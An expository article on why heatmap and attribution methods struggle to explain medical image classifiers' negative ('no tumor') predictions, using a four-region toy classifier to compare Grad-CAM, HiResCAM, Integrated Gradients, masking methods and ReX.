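# Explaining predictions of absence in image classifiers

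## Why a missing feature is hard to point to

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one or more labels from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn how pixels relate to labels from many examples. In medicine they classify X-rays, mammograms and MRI scans, and many of their outputs are negative, such as no tumor, no fracture or no pneumonia. The output doesn't include an explanation, so researchers have built post-hoc methods, which explain a trained model without changing it. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), the most widely used in radiology is the saliency map or heatmap, a colored overlay on the regions that mattered most to the prediction.

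When a scan shows a tumor, a reader can compare the heatmap with it. *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI Using Two-Phase EfficientNetB3 Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a network that sorts brain scans into three kinds of tumor and a fourth class, "no tumor". The paper shows one heatmap for each class. On the glioma scan, the color covers the tumor. On the "no tumor" scan, which the network classified with 100% confidence, the color spreads over the image without a center, and the paper interprets this as "correctly encoding absence of pathology". That may be right, but the heatmap might look much the same if the network had relied on overall brightness or on some trace of the scanner, and the reader has no tumor to compare it with.

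Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) observe in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* that a clinician might explain "no tumor" by describing features of tumors that the scan lacks, while existing tools cannot point to anything absent from the input. This limitation matters in practice because some predictions of absence are wrong. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) includes a brain scan that contains a tumor but that a network classed as "no tumor", which is a false negative. A clinician who asks for an explanation does not yet know whether the prediction is a false negative or a true negative (a correct "no tumor"), so the same researchers tested their method on every scan with a negative prediction, right or wrong.

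### How a classifier arrives at "no"

A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number, and then converts it into a probability. The simplest design has a single output for the finding it is meant to detect, such as a tumor. If the logit is s, the probability of a tumor is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a logit of 0 means 50% and a negative logit means less. The network predicts "no tumor" when this logit is below a threshold. It does not compute a separate score for health. The logit for "no tumor" is −s, so anything that raises one logit lowers the other by the same amount.

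One patient can have several findings, so chest X-ray classifiers often score many at once, each with its own logit and threshold. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two such networks on radiographs from the United States and Vietnam. They counted each pair of radiograph and finding as one decision, which made 303,768 decisions per network. About 7% were positive, and the rest were predictions of absence.

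Some predictions of absence depended more on the threshold than on the score. The researchers had tuned the thresholds at the hospital that supplied the training data. When they moved one of the networks to radiographs from Stanford, its sensitivity for edema (the share of true cases that it flags) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or roughly one case in 121. Yet the network still ranked images with edema above images without it more than 82% of the time. A heatmap of the edema score explains the score, but not why the threshold was set where it was.

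In the four-class brain network, by contrast, "no tumor" is a class with its own logit. Its probability is e^(s_no) divided by the sum of e^(s_k) over all classes k, where s_k is the logit of class k. "No tumor" can be the predicted class because its own logit is high or because the tumor logits are low. We can't tell which from the probability, because adding the same number to every logit leaves every probability unchanged.

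A normal class can also have visible features. *Multi-Class Brain Tumor Classification Using Advanced Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes healthy brains as having a clear difference between white and gray matter and symmetrical ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. These features occupy pixels, so a heatmap could mark them. But a description of the class doesn't show whether a given network uses them.

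### An example with four regions

Suppose an image has four regions, and a classifier extracts from each a number between 0 and 1, the evidence for a lesion there. Call these numbers x1 to x4. The lesion logit depends on the largest of them:

s = 10·max(x1, x2, x3, x4) − 5

Three images will do for most purposes.

| Image | Evidence in regions 1–4 | Logit s | Probability of a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
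| Negative | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Clean | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Positive | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 98.2% |

With the threshold at s = 0, the classifier outputs "lesion" when some region has evidence above 0.5. *Deep Multi-instance Networks with Sparse Label Assignment for Whole Mammogram Classification* (2017) also uses a maximum. It cuts a mammogram into patches, computes a probability of malignancy for each, and takes the highest as the probability for the whole image. The paper notes the drawback that the maximum ignores every patch but one. Likewise, only the 0.2 in region 1 determines the negative image's score.

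Under the formula, a lesion in any one region is enough for "lesion", while "no lesion" requires every region to be clear. Pointing to region 1 can therefore be enough to justify a positive output, but justifying a negative one means checking all four regions, or the whole organ on a real scan.

Machine-learning researchers study this structure as multiple instance learning, where one label covers a bag of items. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) states the rule: a positive label means at least one item is positive, and a negative label means all of them are negative. Swapping the two labels therefore changes the meaning of the task, which it would not do in ordinary classification.

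Trained networks do not necessarily obey the rule. Raff and Holt built artificial datasets with an easy cue that breaks it and a harder cue that respects it, then altered the easy cue at test time. All five prominent deep-learning models they examined failed at least one test. Such models can learn to output "positive" unless they detect some counter-example, so the absence of something unrelated counts as a sign of disease. The four-region formula cannot do this, because raising the evidence in a region never lowers s. A real classifier may well have learned features that count against the target, in which case its negative prediction can be based on something visible in the image.

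Many explanation tools rank the pixels by importance and then assemble an explanation from the top of the list. Chockler and Halpern (2024) argue in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that there is no obvious ranking when a classifier finds no brain tumor, because a tumor can appear in any part of the brain and so all pixels are equally important for the negative classification. This is sound as a claim about where tumors can occur, but the regions of a particular scan still differ a little. In the negative image, region 1 is 0.3 short of the threshold and the other three are each 0.4 short.

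### Attributions and what they compare

An attribution is a number that measures how much a pixel or region contributes to a score, and attributions are usually displayed as a heatmap. Attribution methods fall into three broad families. Gradient methods, such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, calculate attributions from how the score responds to small changes in the pixels or in the network's internal features. Perturbation methods, such as occlusion and LIME, cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Shapley methods, of which SHAP is the best known, use a rule from game theory to give each region its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the regions to the image.

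A feature's contribution has to be measured against a point of comparison. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method rests on assumptions, and they single out the reference image, which many papers call a baseline, as one of them. This image represents the state in which the features are absent. Many methods aim for attributions that add up to the image's score minus the reference's score.

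Sarpong and Commey show the effect with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients credits each input with one half. With (1, 0) as the reference, it credits the first input with 0 and the second with 1. Both results are correct for the reference used.

When a classifier predicts absence, the choice of reference can determine the sign of the total attribution. If the negative image, with its logit of −3, is compared with the clean image as a healthy reference, the attributions sum to −3 − (−5) = +2. On balance they count toward a lesion, although the output is "no lesion". With the positive image as a diseased reference, they sum to −3 − 4 = −7. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats the reference as a neutral input on the decision boundary, where the logit in this example is 0, which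 gives a total of −3. For the positive image, the total is +9 against the clean image and +4 against a neutral one, so both point toward a lesion. A reader therefore needs to know the reference to interpret a warm color on a negative scan.

To remove part of an image, software commonly fills it with black pixels, a blurred copy of the image, or random noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) warns that a black or gray patch looks empty to people but can carry information for a network, depending on the images it learned from.

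Medical images pose a further difficulty because some diseases appear as the absence of a normal feature. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: a chest X-ray of a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) can lack the normal lung boundary, and a pressure recording of the esophagus can lack the normal waves. A reference of zeros may match these diseased values, leaving no difference between image and reference in the areas where it should be largest.

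Geiger and colleagues separate two standards for a reference. "Basic missingness" requires only that the classifier's score for the target be near neutral. "Semantic missingness" also requires the reference to be a plausible scan close to the original, which in practice means a clinically normal version of the same image. This works when the original scan is diseased, but a healthy scan is nearly identical to its normal version, so there is almost no difference to attribute.

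### The presence assumption

Explaining a prediction with a heatmap assumes that whatever explains the prediction is in the image and can be highlighted. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) state in *What is Missing?* that attribution methods by construction highlight only features present in the input. They contrast this with medical diagnosis, where a doctor may give more weight to a symptom the patient lacks than to dozens of bodily processes that are working properly.

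Research practice often follows the assumption without stating it. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applies seven attribution methods to a 14-class chest X-ray classifier, but only for confirmed positive cases. The display can also leave out evidence against a finding. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) points out that Grad-CAM-type maps include only positive evidence, whereas its own maps show evidence for a finding in red and evidence against it in blue. Blue is useful where something visible counts against the finding, but an absent lesion has no pixels to color.

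Some researchers have dropped the assumption that an explanation must point to something present. They look for pertinent negatives, which are things that must stay absent for the classification to hold, or for encoded absences, which are concepts whose presence would lower a neuron's activation.

### What "why absent?" can mean

Part of the difficulty lies in the question, since people who ask why a classifier output "no tumor" may want quite different things.

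Users may want to know what in the image supports "no". Ordinary heatmaps address this question, and they can answer it well for a classifier with a normal class. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* reports an Integrated Gradients map of a scan without a tumor, with positive and negative contributions side by side, and takes the mixture as a sign that the model combined several features to confirm normality. The four-region classifier allows no such answer because none of its inputs can be evidence against a lesion, and the low values in the negative image are only a lack of evidence for one.

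Or they may want to know what one would have to add to get "yes". Kelly and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate question from the search for supporting features, and answer it with a counterfactual image, a changed version of the scan that the classifier puts in another class. Changing a single region of the negative image can do this in four ways: raising region 1 from 0.2 to just above 0.5, or raising any one of the other three from 0.1 to the same level. The answer describes the model and may have little to do with disease. A small change that no doctor would recognize as pathology might flip the output, and Kelly and colleagues think this is exactly the kind of discrepancy an audit should reveal.

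A clinician may instead want to know which places were checked. Chockler and Halpern describe how an expert radiologist might justify "no tumor" to a colleague by pointing to the most suspicious regions and explaining why the features there do not indicate a tumor. For the negative image, this would be a list of four readings with region 1 at the top. The logit does not contain that list, because evidence of (0.2, 0, 0, 0) and evidence of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) both give −3. A faulty classifier that registered 0 for region 4 on every image, whether or not there was a lesion, would also give the negative image −3.

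## Gradient-based heatmaps on scans without the finding

The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as the pixel gets brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes this rate for every pixel, so gradient methods are fast. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these gradients to draw a saliency map, which highlights the areas of an image that distinguish a given class.

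In the four-region classifier, the logit is ten times the largest value, minus 5. The gradient is therefore (10, 0, 0, 0) for both the negative image (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the positive image, which has 0.9 in region 1. The two maps are identical because a gradient describes how the logit would respond to a small change in the image, and here that response is the same with or without a lesion. In the clean image, all four regions tie for the largest value, so the gradient has no unique value. Some software would give 10 to one region, and some would give 2.5 to each.

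Pixel-level gradient maps are also noisy on real images. Draelos and Carin (2020) note in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that these maps tend to look like white noise and in practice do not differ by class. By 2020, other researchers had moved the calculation from the pixels to a later layer of the network.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

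A convolutional network passes an image through many layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combined these grids into a heatmap for any class the user chooses. For a logit s and feature maps A_1 to A_K, the method has three steps:

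1. Compute the gradient of s with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map. This gives feature map k a single weight, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s/∂A_k(i,j).
3. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Software then usually rescales the result to between 0 and 1, enlarges it and lays it over the image.

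Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the features with a positive influence on the chosen class. They reasoned that negative values probably belong to other categories in the image. That makes sense for a photograph of a dog and a cat, but a healthy brain scan has no second object for the negative values to belong to. If a tumor detector has learned any features that count against a tumor, they would show up in the negative values, which the ReLU deletes.

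Draelos and Carin found a different flaw, in the averaging step. The same feature may count toward a finding in one part of an image and against it in another, and an average hides the difference. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

M = Σ_k (∂s/∂A_k) ⊙ A_k

The symbol ⊙ stands for cell-by-cell multiplication. Suppose the network ends in one fully connected layer, so that the logit is a weighted sum of all the cells plus a constant b, called the bias: s = w·A + b. The gradient is then w, and each cell of M is the amount that the corresponding cell of A added to the logit. The map sums to s − b. The bias has no location in the image, so it does not appear on the map.

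Many common networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, average each feature map before the final layer. Each feature map's weight is then the same in every cell, and Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer. The two methods differ for networks without this averaging. Neither method has a guarantee if the network ends in several fully connected layers.

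We can try both on the small example by treating the four evidence values as one feature map with four cells. The average gradient is 10/4 = 2.5.

| Method | Negative image, raw | Negative image, rescaled | Positive image, raw | Positive image, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 |
| HiResCAM | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

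Rescaling here means dividing by the largest value. Grad-CAM colors regions 2 to 4, which had no effect on the score. It colors them much more strongly on the negative image, where no region stands out. A reader might conclude from this even spread that the classifier used the whole image to classify it as normal, but only region 1 determined the score. HiResCAM correctly colors only region 1, but its rescaled maps of the two images are identical because rescaling removes the difference between the raw values of 2 and 9.

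In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues took each photograph and drew a Grad-CAM map for each of the network's five most likely classes. They rejected a class if its map's highest value fell below a threshold, and counted the rejection as correct if the class was missing from the photograph. This threshold is only useful on raw values, because a rescaled map has a maximum of 1 unless it is blank. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for an earlier method. These scores combine correct rejections with correct localizations of objects that were present, so we can't tell how accurate the rejections were.

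In another test, they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the dog's breed a probability of about 10^−20. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked the right places. The researchers present this as robustness, but it also means that a sharp, well-placed hot spot can appear for a class to which the network gives almost no probability. On a false negative, such a map could lead a clinician to the missed tumor, but a hot spot is not evidence that the network detected anything.

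### Normal scans in a chest CT model

In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) applied HiResCAM to a medical classifier and discussed in an appendix how to read the HiResCAM maps on normal scans. Their dataset, RAD-ChestCT, has 36,316 chest CT scans, and they used labels for 80 findings in the lungs, the heart and the area around the heart.

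Their network, AxialNet, treats a scan as a stack of horizontal slices. It computes a score for every finding in every slice and averages the slice scores to get the logit. Averaging lets a clear slice offset a suspicious one, unlike the maximum used in the four-region classifier. In a smaller comparison on 1,000 validation scans, averaging also worked better, with a median AUROC (the chance that a scan with the finding outscores one without it) of 67.5%, against 65.5% with a maximum. The slice scores are available for negative scans too, so a clinician could see how each level of the chest scored. This is similar to a radiologist listing the places they checked, although a low score doesn't prove that the network would have detected a lesion in that slice.

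Averaging is a linear operation, so HiResCAM's guarantee carries over to AxialNet. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee here. On some scans, it marked the heart or the body wall for groundglass, opacity and aspiration, which are lung findings, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. Draelos and Carin suspect that these findings activate a feature for light gray tissue. The heart is a lighter gray than the lung next to it, so a method that weights whole features would then mark the heart.

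HiResCAM also revealed a shortcut that matters for negative predictions. An early version of AxialNet relied on fat in the body wall to predict atherosclerosis in the great vessels. It gave an overweight patient with the disease a probability 170% above the mean, but a thinner patient with obvious calcifications only 108% above it. Such a network could miss disease because a patient is thin, and a heatmap would show little of that error because the absence of fat lowered the score. Retraining the network with a penalty for using the wrong organs raised the thinner patient's figure to 157%. Across the test set, the share of HiResCAM attention inside the correct organs rose from 20.7% to 27.6%, but the median AUROC over all 80 findings fell from 70.9% to 68.2%.

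In their appendix, Draelos and Carin define a normal scan as one whose labels are all negative. On such a scan, a HiResCAM map still marks in red the regions that most raise the score for the selected finding. The red does not mean that the network predicts the finding, and they explain why with two four-pixel maps.

| Prediction | Raw values (top row; bottom row) | After ReLU and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
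| True negative | −3, 1; −4, 1 | 0, 1; 0, 1 |
| False positive | 2, −1; 4, 2 | 0.5, 0; 1, 0.5 |

In the true negative, the raw values sum to −5, and only two small positive values support the finding. The ReLU sets the −3 and the −4 to zero, and both remaining values end up at full brightness. In the false positive, the raw values sum to +7, but the processed values sum to 2 in both maps, and the true negative has more pixels at full brightness.

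Draelos and Carin add that relatively high values turn red even if they are not positive. This would happen with rescaling alone. If a ReLU is applied first, a map with only negative values becomes all zeros and stays blank. With a ReLU, a normal scan therefore gets a bright map only if at least one pixel raises the score, however slightly, and most scans probably have such a pixel.

They propose no change to the method, but they say that without the ReLU and the rescaling, and with one color scale for all scans, a true negative would be mostly purple and a false positive mostly red. The small example supports part of this. On a fixed scale from 0 to 10, region 1 would have 20% of full color in the negative image and 90% in the positive image, so a reader could tell the two apart. But the negative image would have no purple, because its values are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Its prediction is negative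 only because of the bias of −5, which the map doesn't show. A network can easily learn a strongly negative bias for a rare finding, so a reader would need the bias printed beside the map.

Draelos and Carin write that it is not possible to explain what a Grad-CAM map of a normal CT scan means, because the method guarantees no connection between a highlighted place and the score. This objection applies to networks like AxialNet. In a standard ResNet or DenseNet, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are equivalent, so a Grad-CAM map of a normal scan has the same meaning as a HiResCAM map and the same problem with rescaling.

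Even with HiResCAM, the researchers saw little pattern in the maps of normal scans. They say a map might sometimes mark an area that resembles an abnormality but isn't one. Their illustration comes from a single normal scan, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Classifiers with a single output

A heatmap can show evidence for absence by keeping the negative values or by mapping the "absent" score. If a network has a separate class for "no tumor", the software can take the gradient of that class's logit. Many binary classifiers have only one output, however, and standard Grad-CAM software then maps the positive class even when the model predicts absence.

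*Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) corrects this by taking the gradient of the absolute value |z| of the logit z. This leaves the gradients unchanged for a positive prediction and flips their signs for a negative one, so features that push the logit further below zero receive positive weights and pass through the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues had flipped the sign in the same way in 2016, to mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident in a class. Zhang and colleagues added a rule that ties the sign to the prediction.

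With this correction, the raw Grad-CAM values for the negative image become −0.5, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The ReLU sets them all to zero, so the map is blank. This is the right result, because no region can be evidence against a lesion in this classifier and the prediction comes from the bias.

Some trained networks behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues studied a network that predicts 40 attributes of a face, such as glasses or a hat, from photographs in the CelebA collection. For each attribute they drew a mask over the part of the face where they expected the evidence to be, and measured the share of the heatmap inside it. They compared the original network with a version trained to give rare and common labels equal weight. Four of the attributes show the pattern:

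| Attribute | Photographs with it | Original: predicted present | Original: predicted absent | Balanced: predicted present | Balanced: predicted absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48% | 0.556 | 0.547 | 0.554 | 0.651 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.710 | 0.001 | 0.770 | 0.571 |
| Wearing hat | 4.9% | 0.886 | 0.002 | 0.872 | 0.622 |
| No beard | 83% | 0.181 | 0.527 | 0.732 | 0.527 |

When the original network predicted that a face had no glasses, almost none of the heatmap fell around the eyes. For some attributes the average map was blank, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prediction came from the bias alone. For others the color was in the corners of the photograph. They interpret the corners as a second bias, because a corner contains nothing useful and its features are therefore much the same in every photograph and can serve as a constant.

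The "no beard" row helps to separate the effect of predicting absence from the effect of predicting the more common label. Because most faces in the collection have no beard, the network ignored the expected region when it predicted that this label applied. The problem therefore arose when the network predicted the more common label, whether that label stood for presence or absence. In medical data, the more common label is nearly always absence. About 93% of the chest X-ray decisions that Chapagai and colleagues examined were negative.

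Balanced training moved the evidence for absence back to the face. For hats, it lowered the false negative rate from 7.8% to 2.8% but raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 1.5%. The researchers also compared corrected and uncorrected maps of the same negative predictions from the balanced network. The corrected maps concentrated on the expected location, while the uncorrected maps marked various other places.

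Grad-CAM itself causes some of the blankness. When the original network predicted that a person was not bald, Grad-CAM placed 0.1% of its map on the forehead, while HiResCAM placed 14% there. The researchers also drew the masks by intuition and used the same architecture for both networks. The results are about faces, and it is unknown whether they hold for tumor detectors, but they make it plausible that a negative medical prediction has no visual basis, in which case a blank map is the correct explanation.

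### Integrated Gradients and the score of the reference

The methods above use the gradient at one point, the image itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference image x′ to the image x. The attribution of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

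F is the output being explained. The first factor is the difference between the image and the reference at pixel i, and the integral is the average gradient for that pixel along the path. The method satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions sum exactly to F(x) − F(x′). For images, the paper suggests a black reference and notes that for most networks one can choose a reference with an output near zero.

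This choice suits positive predictions. If F is a probability and the reference has a probability near zero, the attributions sum to nearly F(x). In the four-region example, the clean image has a lesion probability of 0.7%, so the attributions sum to 97.5 percentage points for the positive image but only 4 for the negative image, which has a lesion probability of 4.7%.

If F is the logit, the amounts are larger, but they depend heavily on the reference:

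| Reference | Evidence in the reference | Attributions for the negative image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (clean image) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | +2 |
| Diseased in every region | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −7, 0, 0, 0 | −7 |
| Diseased in region 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.11, 0, −7.11, 0 | −7 |

With the healthy reference, region 1 has the largest value all along the path, so it receives all of the evidence for a lesion, 0.2 × 10 = 2. The other −5 of the logit comes from the reference. Completeness applies only to the difference between the two images' logits, so the attributions don't explain the −5, which is the reason for the prediction.

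The diseased reference gives the expected sign. As the path runs from 0.9 everywhere to the negative image, the values of all four regions fall. Region 1's value falls the least and stays the largest throughout, so region 1 receives the entire −7 and the three clearer regions receive nothing. The heatmap therefore shows the most suspicious region in the image as the only reason for "no lesion".

In the last row, the reference has its lesion in region 3. That region has the largest value for the first eight-ninths of the path, and nearly all of the attribution moves there. The negative image is the same in all three rows. Using a diseased reference requires choosing where the lesion would have been, and the heatmap then mostly marks the chosen location.

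Later work has changed the path as well as the reference. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight path but keeps an uninformative reference, such as a black image, with a score near zero. A new path can divide the total differently among the regions. If a path from the clean image first raised region 2 to 0.1 and then region 1 to 0.2, each would receive 1. The sum would still be 2, because every path between the same two images gives the same sum.

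### Healthy references from generative models

Geiger and colleagues' "semantic missingness" requires a reference to be a plausible, clinically normal version of the same scan. They make these references with two kinds of image generator.

The first generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Starting from the compressed version of a diseased scan, an algorithm adjusts the numbers step by step until the classifier is 99% confident that the reconstruction is normal, or until it has taken 50 steps. The second generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It adds enough noise to the scan to blur the disease but keep the broad anatomy, then removes the noise while steering the image toward the healthy class. This generator does not use the classifier, so the reference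 image can't simply exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

The researchers tested both on three datasets: esophageal pressure recordings (manometry), chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, and brain MRI scans with tumors. For each of 620 diseased test images, they compared the Integrated Gradients map with an expert's outline of the disease. One metric was the share of the attribution that fell outside the outline (lower is better). Another was the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the attributions separate pixels inside the outline from those outside (higher is better). Each cell below gives these two metrics in that order.

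| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 85%, 0.19 | 92%, 0.12 | 65%, 0.39 |
| Blurred copy | 89%, 0.12 | 87%, 0.14 | 81%, 0.21 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 75%, 0.23 | 85%, 0.15 | 60%, 0.44 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72%, 0.32 | 88%, 0.13 | 61%, 0.45 |

As references, the healthy versions did clearly better than a black image on manometry, where black can coincide with the diseased values. On chest X-rays the blurred copy was nearly as good, and 85% of the attribution in even the best map fell outside the disease. The healthy versions did less well as explanations in themselves. When the researchers used the plain difference between a scan and its healthy version as the heatmap, 87% to 97% of it fell outside the outline.

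A heatmap that matches an expert's outline is medically plausible, but it may not show what the classifier used. Draelos and Carin make this objection to all scores based on such matches, since a network may have used something outside the lesion. Geiger and colleagues tried to test faithfulness to the classifier by replacing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how fast the classifier's confidence fell. They set this test aside because the results changed with the replacement value and a map they had restricted to the outlined disease did not reliably score best.

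They also prove that an ideal reference, which differs from the scan only in the pixels that carry the disease, gives those pixels all of the attribution and every other pixel zero. To test less perfect references, they inserted tumor-shaped objects into healthy brain scans, so that the original scan was the exact healthy version. The maps gradually worsened as the reference became less like the original scan.

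The same proof gives an empty map for a healthy scan, because the scan is its own ideal healthy version. If the negative image is its own reference, the attributions are (0, 0, 0, 0). They sum to 0, as completeness requires, but leave the logit of −3 unexplained. Geiger and colleagues report no results on healthy scans, which have no diseased region to outline and so could not be scored with these metrics.

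In practice the map would not be quite empty. If the classifier is already 99% confident that a scan is normal, the autoencoder's algorithm would have little or nothing to adjust, and the reference would be a slightly inaccurate reconstruction of the scan. The heatmap would consist of the reconstruction errors, weighted by the gradient, and after rescaling these could look like findings.

A confident false negative would be more troublesome. The autoencoder's algorithm stops when the classifier predicts no tumor, which it already does here with the tumor in place. The tumor would stay in the reference, so the map wouldn't mark the area the clinician most needs to see. The diffusion model doesn't depend on the classifier and might remove the tumor. Integrated Gradients would then show how much the tumor had raised the score, which would be useful even if the increase was too small to change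 the prediction.

### Comparing a scan with a group

A single reference image always brings in accidental details of its own. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM* (2025), compare an image with a whole group of reference images that the user selects. Their method averages each feature map of the image to get a list of numbers z, and does the same for every image in the group, whose mean is μ. The weights are

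w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

where S measures how much the group's members vary among themselves. A feature gets a large weight if the image differs from the group in it and the group's members are similar to one another. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, as in Grad-CAM.

The comparison group determines what a DiffCAM heatmap explains. To explain why a handwritten digit is a 9, DiffCAM compares it with all the other digits. To explain why it is not a 0, DiffCAM compares it with zeros, and the map marks the lower part of the 9. The same procedure could compare a healthy chest X-ray with pneumonia cases, but the medical tests involved finding disease that was present. On one pneumonia dataset, DiffCAM had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.492, against 0.467 for Grad-CAM. On the harder task of outlining collapsed lungs, the figures were 0.093 and 0.076.

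DiffCAM has the same limitation as the rest of its family when explaining absence. It multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's activation at each location, so a feature for cloudy lung tissue that is inactive throughout a healthy scan adds nothing to the map, however large its weight. This problem doesn't arise for the 9 because it has a stroke that a 0 lacks, which gives the map pixels to highlight, but a healthy lung may have no such extra feature.

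The sign also depends on the group, as it did with Integrated Gradients. In the four-region example, the average evidence is 0.125 in the negative image and 0.3 in the positive image. When the negative image is compared with a group of images like the positive one, the weight is negative and so are all four regions, with region 1 twice as negative as the others. When it is compared with a group of nearly clean images, all four regions are positive. DiffCAM also does not use the classifier's output, so it works with networks that make no predictions. However, its map shows how a scan differs from a group, and the classifier may have relied on something else.

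*Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) replaces the weighted sum of feature maps with a small network, trained on each image to find the smallest mask that preserves the classifier's prediction and internal activations. On a brain MRI slice with a tumor, the mask kept the tumor's core and the swelling around it. On a healthy slice, it kept the outer boundary of the brain and tissue near the center. This mask is sharper than the diffuse heatmaps of healthy scans, though the paper shows only one healthy slice. The pixels it kept are enough for the classifier to output "healthy", but it hides much of the brain, and a tumor could be there.

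## Masking parts of an image when there is nothing to hide

Masking methods such as occlusion and LIME don't need gradients or any other access to the network's layers, so people can use them on commercial models with private internals. Researchers call such tools black-box methods.

Occlusion, the simplest of them, covers one region at a time and records how much the score changes. Suppose the fill, the value that replaces a covered region, is 0. In the positive image (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), covering region 1 lowers the lesion logit by 8, from 4 to −4. In the negative image (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), it lowers the logit by 1, from −3 to −4. Covering any other region has no effect in either image, so both maps mark only region 1. But in the negative image, covering that region makes the classifier more confident of "no lesion", so the map shows the evidence against the prediction.

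LIME divides the image into segments of similar pixels, covers random selections of them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the classifier's score from which segments are visible. Each segment's weight in this model is its attribution. For the negative image, a linear fit to the logits of all 16 possible selections, each counted equally, gives region 1 a weight of 1.125 and the other regions 0.125 each. All four weights are positive, so they raise the score for a lesion. The "no lesion" prediction comes from the constant term, −4.31, which is not attributed to any region.

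RISE covers the image with random patterns and gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which that pixel stays visible. If the score is the probability of "no lesion", region 1 of the negative image gets 95.3% and the other regions get 96.7%. The scores are high and almost uniform across the map because the classifier outputs "no lesion" whatever the mask covers.

### How ReX searches for an explanation

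Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe a tool called ReX, which returns a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the classifier's label. It rests on a general definition of explanation by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which Chockler and Halpern adapted to images. ReX works as follows:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles, called superpixels.
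2. Cover the superpixels in every combination, usually with a fill of 0, and record the model's label for each masked image. Fifteen combinations leave at least one superpixel visible. One of these is the original image, so 14 new queries are enough.
3. Give each superpixel a responsibility of 1/k. Here k is the size of the smallest combination that contains the superpixel and keeps the original label with no superpixel to spare. If there is no such combination, the responsibility is 0.
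4. Cut the superpixels with high responsibility into four again and repeat. If the label depends on two superpixels together, keep one visible while dividing the other. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility.
5. Start again from other random cuts, for example 20 times. Each time, share a superpixel's responsibility evenly among its pixels, and average the results.
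6. Rank the pixels by responsibility. Cover the whole image, then uncover pixels from the top of the ranking until the model outputs the original label.

Finding an exact answer would require testing every subset of pixels, which is not feasible, so the result may include a few unnecessary pixels. On ordinary photographs, the explanations covered 3% to 5% of the image on average.

On the positive image, we can treat each region as one superpixel. The classifier outputs "lesion" for every combination that shows region 1 and "no lesion" for every combination that hides it. Region 1 therefore has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, so ReX uncovers region 1 and stops.

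On the negative image, all the combinations give "no lesion", and so does the fully covered image. No region is needed, so all four have a responsibility of 0 and can't be ranked. The published algorithm uncovers a pixel before it queries the model, so it would stop after the first one and return whichever pixel happened to be listed first.

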